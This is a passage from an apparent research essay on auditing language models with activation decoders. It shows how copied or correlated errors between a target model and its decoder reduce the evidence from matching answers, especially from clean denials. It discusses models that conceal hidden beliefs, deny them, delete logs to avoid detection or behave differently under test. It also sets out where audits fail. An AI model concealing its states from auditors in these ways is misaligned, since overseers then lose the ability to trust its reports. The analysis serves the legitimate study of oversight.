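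Using a decoder with different weights prevents some shared errors. For example, if only Llama has learned to conceal a piece of information, a Qwen decoder can't inherit that behavior. An outside model can also expose conventions that two models developed by training together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) swaps in an independent evaluator to find wording that is meaningful only to the jointly trained verbalizer and reconstructor.

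But models from different families also make the same mistakes. In Lederman and Mahowald's injection experiments, "apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama. Torrielli and colleagues found the same unfounded confidence in oracles from Qwen and Gemma, which they attribute to how chat models behave in general. Decoders can also share training data. The Llama and Ministral decoders in Millicent Li's study were both trained on *LatentQA* answers written by OpenAI's o1, so both could learn the same errors from those answers. These findings don't establish how often two families make the same errors on hidden states, but they make it unsafe to assume that the errors are uncorrelated.

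The Eiffel Tower conversation is a hard case for any of these decoders. Llama, Qwen and Gemma have all learned from large amounts of text that places the tower in Paris. If the activation represents only the tower, a decoder from any of the three families could answer "French".

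## How much agreement between model and decoder is worth

When the target and its decoder both answer that the target assumed the user was French, an auditor can be more confident of this than with either answer alone. How much more confident depends on how often both would answer "French" if the target had assumed nothing about the user's nationality.

Write $B$ for the state in question, here that the target takes the user to be French, and $S^+$ and $D^+$ for a positive answer from the model and from the decoder. Bayes' rule gives

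$$\frac{P(B\mid S^+,D^+)}{P(\neg B\mid S^+,D^+)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(\neg B)}\times\frac{P(S^+,D^+\mid B)}{P(S^+,D^+\mid \neg B)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the auditor has learned nothing from the two answers. If it is 16, the answers have multiplied the odds by 16.

### What independence requires

Two sources are independent, in the sense that matters here, if an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely once the true state is given. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, use this condition for scientific instruments. For the model and its decoder, it means that

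$$P(S^+,D^+\mid B)=P(S^+\mid B)\,P(D^+\mid B),$$

and that the same equation holds with $\neg B$ in place of $B$.

Two good thermometers can be independent given the true temperature and still nearly always agree, because both respond to it. They would be dependent if, on days when the temperature was exactly 20 degrees, one tended to read high whenever the other did. Independence also does not imply accuracy, since a coin toss is independent of every instrument.

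### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers once hoped that having the teams work separately would make the versions' errors independent. If each version fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together once in a million cases.

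Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases.

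Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected by chance from their individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students shared no code, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people who have never met make the same mistakes there.

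Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one task and didn't claim that using several versions is useless. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both the finding and the caution. They gave the agents the same specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting still helped: a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three only 131 times. Combining sources with correlated errors can therefore be worthwhile,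 though it helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

A majority vote among programs falls further short of its potential benefit when the same model wrote all of them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

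### What two matching answers are worth

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how quickly copying reduces the value of agreement. Suppose the prior probability of the belief is 10%, and the model and the decoder are each right 80% of the time, whether or not the target has the belief. The decoder repeats the model's answer with probability $r$ and otherwise judges independently.

If the belief is present, the model says "French" with probability 0.8. The decoder joins it either by repeating the answer, with probability $r$, or by judging correctly on its own, with probability $0.8(1-r)$. If the belief is absent, the model wrongly says "French" with probability 0.2, and the decoder joins it with probability $r+0.2(1-r)$. The likelihood ratio is therefore

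$$\mathrm{LR}(r)=\frac{0.8\,[\,r+0.8(1-r)\,]}{0.2\,[\,r+0.2(1-r)\,]}.$$

With $r=0$ this ratio is $0.64/0.04=16$. With $r=0.5$ it is $0.72/0.12=6$, and with $r=1$ it is $0.8/0.2=4$, the same as for the model's answer alone. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so a ratio of 16 raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of $16/25$, or 64%.

| $r$ | Likelihood ratio of two positive answers | Probability of the belief afterwards | How often the two sources agree |
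|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 64% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 51% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 40% | 84% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 100% |

The likelihood ratio falls fastest at low rates of copying, and is already over 40% lower when the decoder repeats the model one time in five. The table also shows why a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a decoder works well. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time should agree in 68% of cases, so agreement in 84% of cases is evidence of copying.

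### Asking one instrument twice

Philosophers have long held that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than the same amount of similar evidence does. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability $\rho$, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth. For a single measured quantity, the two instruments give more support only if

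$$1-2(1-a)(1-\rho)>0.$$

If $a$ and $\rho$ are both small, two reports from one instrument support the hypothesis more than two reports from separate instruments. In an example with both at 0.2, reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80, while reports from separate instruments raise it to 0.77. A randomizer that rarely produces a "yes" is unlikely to produce two, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

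This may be why asking the same question repeatedly helps identify secret words. When an activation oracle doesn't know the word, its answers tend to vary, so eight matching answers out of ten are unlikely to occur by chance.

But an unreliable source may be systematically biased rather than random. Claveau (2013) makes this assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, and Claveau and Grenier apply it to Bovens and Hartmann's cases in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. A biased source gives the same answer every time, so its second report adds nothing. With the numbers from the example above, one instrument now raises the probability only to about 0.65, while two still raise it to 0.77.

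A decoder that infers "French" from the Eiffel Tower is biased in this way. If the target model has the same weights and makes the same inference when asked, the two are closer to one biased instrument than to two independent ones.

Claveau and Grenier find that the general rule about varied evidence can still fail when the reports concern different consequences of a hypothesis, even if the sources are probably reliable. They call it at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". But for an auditor who can choose a second source, their comparison clearly shows that, all else being equal, a source with its own reasons for going wrong gives more support than one that shares the first source's reasons.

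Bovens and Hartmann also show that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can lower an auditor's confidence in the hypothesis, because the auditor suspects that the instrument answers "yes" to everything. Likewise, if an oracle made from Qwen answers "No" to five different questions about hidden motives, the auditor should remember that Bauer and colleagues found such oracles answering "No" whatever the question.

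### A denial and a positive decoding

When the model and the decoder disagree, their answers don't always cancel. Suppose a concealing model admits a state 10% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. (These numbers are also illustrative.) It denies the state 90% or 95% of the time, so a denial is almost equally likely either way. If an independent decoder is right 80% of the time and reports the state, then

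$$\frac{P(S^-,D^+\mid B)}{P(S^-,D^+\mid\neg B)}=\frac{0.90}{0.95}\times\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 3.8.$$

The probability rises from a prior of 10% to 30%, almost the 31% that the decoder's answer alone would give. If the model had been candid and right 80% of the time, its denial would have had a likelihood ratio of $0.2/0.8$, exactly cancelling the decoder's, and the probability would have stayed at 10%.

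The auditor usually doesn't know which kind of model this is. If each kind is equally likely, whether or not the state is present, the probability rises to about 22%. An auditor who assumes concealment from the start can explain away any denial, so evidence for concealment has to come from elsewhere, such as other topics on which the model denies things it demonstrably knows.

Copying doesn't reduce the value of this kind of disagreement. A decoder can't contradict the model while copying it, so any contradiction must come from the decoder's own reading. In the calculation, the factor $1-r$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This result assumes that the decoder's own readings are still right 80% of the time, which may not be true of a decoder that sometimes copies.

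Matching denials are much more sensitive to copying. If the concealing model and the decoder both report that the state is absent, the probability that it is present falls from 10% to 2.6% with an independent decoder, to 6.6% with $r=0.5$, and only to 9.5% with $r=1$. A clean result from a decoder that has inherited the model's concealment is therefore almost no evidence that the state is absent. This is worrying because auditors mostly hope for clean results and have the least reason to question them.

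### Outside instruments with the same errors

An activation oracle's answer is an external reading by the tests in earlier sections, but that doesn't determine $r$. External readings can share an error, as when two thermometers from a batch with a misprinted scale both show a fever the patient doesn't have.

Sources can also have correlated errors with no copying at all. Take only the cases where the target has no belief about nationality, and suppose that half the messages mention a French landmark. When they do, the model and the decoder each wrongly say "French" 35% of the time, and otherwise 5% of the time. Each source is then wrong 20% of the time overall, as before. But both are wrong in

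$$\tfrac12(0.35^2)+\tfrac12(0.05^2)=6.25\%$$

of cases instead of 4%, even though they err independently within each kind of message. If they still recognise a real belief independently 80% of the time, two positive answers have a ratio of about 10 instead of 16. For a message that does mention a landmark, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower, the ratio is only $(0.8/0.35)^2$, about 5.

The second source in this calculation could be a linear probe or a decoder from another company. Large comparisons of language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on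 errors somewhat more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company, so a more accurate decoder may not be a more independent one.

Adding more sources doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. (Neither study measured errors about hidden states.)

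A common origin does not always make $r$ large. If a model errs mostly because it avoids mentioning gender, while its copy errs mostly by guessing from stereotypes, the two may be wrong about quite different users, so an auditor has to measure how much their errors overlap.

### Measuring the shared errors

To count the cases where the model and the decoder are both wrong, researchers need targets whose hidden states are known, such as models with planted facts. Millicent Li and colleagues confirmed that their target had learned its invented facts and that an untrained model couldn't guess them. Any such test should include both checks. It also needs targets without the planted fact, so that researchers can count false positives.

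Tests with planted secrets probably underestimate $r$, because they leave out the associations that both models learned before the planting. A harder test would use two versions of the target, one trained to treat people who mention the tower as French and the other to treat them as American tourists. Researchers would give both versions the same message. For the second version, the obvious guess of "French" is wrong, and researchers could count how often the model and the decoder both output it anyway.

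Nogueira and colleagues give a simple formula for the overlap that chance would produce. If one source is wrong in $F_S$ of $T$ cases and the other in $F_D$, independent errors would coincide in about

$$E=\frac{F_S F_D}{T}$$

cases. Suppose each source is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, so that $E=40$, but both are wrong in 120. In the terms of the worked example, the estimate is

$$\hat r=\frac{0.12-0.04}{0.2\times0.8}=0.5.$$

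For two equally accurate sources, this is the ordinary correlation between their errors.

Nogueira and colleagues, like Knight and Leveson, report a $z$-score, which is the excess over $E$ divided by the standard deviation expected if the errors were independent. In this example $z$ is about 16. With 100 cases in the same proportions, it would be about 5, but $\hat r$ would still be 0.5. A large $z$ is strong evidence that the errors are dependent, but an auditor needs $r$ to discount an agreement. Small tests leave $r$ quite uncertain. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so an estimate of 0.1 would be compatible with ratios from less than 9 to 16.

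Several details can distort the count:

- The definition of independence takes the true state as given, so researchers should count separately for targets with the state and targets without it.
- Refusals can inflate the count. One solution is to require a choice, as Donnelly and colleagues did in some of their tests by making the oracle's next word either "evaluation" or "deployment".
- Hard cases inflate the overlap. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately from ordinary tests for this reason, and a decoder study could separate texts that suggest an answer from texts that don't.

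Comparing a copy's errors with those of an equally accurate decoder from another model family would show how much of the copy's overlap with the model comes from being a copy. Researchers could also test decoders made from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and from a sibling model. But outside auditors can seldom get early checkpoints, and decoders are rarely equally accurate.

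Bersia and Gaintseva ran the closest existing experiment, varying which model's activations an oracle trained on. They tested targets and oracles under the same five kinds of prompt, including requests for uninformative text and for something unrelated to the secret, but they reported the two sets of results separately rather than case by case, as a joint count would require. Their oracles often remained confident while favouring a wrong word, so a decoder's confidence wouldn't have revealed the blind spot.

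Swapping in activations from another run can help explain a high $r$, since an answer that stays the same probably didn't come from the activations. An answer that changes is harder to interpret, because the decoder may have recovered only the words of the other text. Comparing the two versions of the target described above avoids this problem, because both process the same words.

### Checks that need no decoder

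An independent check can be worth more than a second decoder. In the worked example with $r=0.5$, two positive answers left the probability at 40%. A positive result from an independent check that is also right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 73%. Even if the decoder always repeats the model, the same result raises the probability from 31% to 64%. Three kinds of check don't rely on a copy to interpret an activation.

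One way to get evidence without a decoder is to intervene on the target. An auditor could take an activation from a message about the Shibuya Crossing, put it into the target's run on the Eiffel Tower message, and ask for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the target answers in yen instead of euros, the activation affected the reply. But the activation might have carried only the landmark, with later layers supplying the currency. An altered activation may also produce behaviour that would never occur naturally, and a failed intervention proves little if the same information also reaches the reply by another route. If the steering vector comes from a natural language autoencoder, the test again relies on one of the copies.

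Another check is to search the training data, as Anthropic's researchers did for the model that answered English prompts in Russian. The documents don't depend on the target's weights or the decoder's. But usually only the developer can search them, and they show what a model could have learned, not what it represented in a particular conversation. A search can also miss a real secret. The Taboo models that Karvonen and colleagues audited had learned their secret words from hints, so searching that data for a secret word such as "moon" would have found nothing.

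The last source of evidence is the target's behaviour. The target may deny having assumed anything about the user and still explain how to renew a French driving licence. Behaviour is unusually direct evidence of a belief about a user, because Choi and colleagues measure the belief by such replies. It is weaker evidence of a motive, because a model might delete a log file either to save space or to avoid detection. A model may also behave differently during the audit if it suspects it is being tested.

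Behavioural checks can reintroduce correlated errors when another language model judges the replies, as is often the case. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. They recommend using cases with known answers to measure the error for each pair of judge and model.
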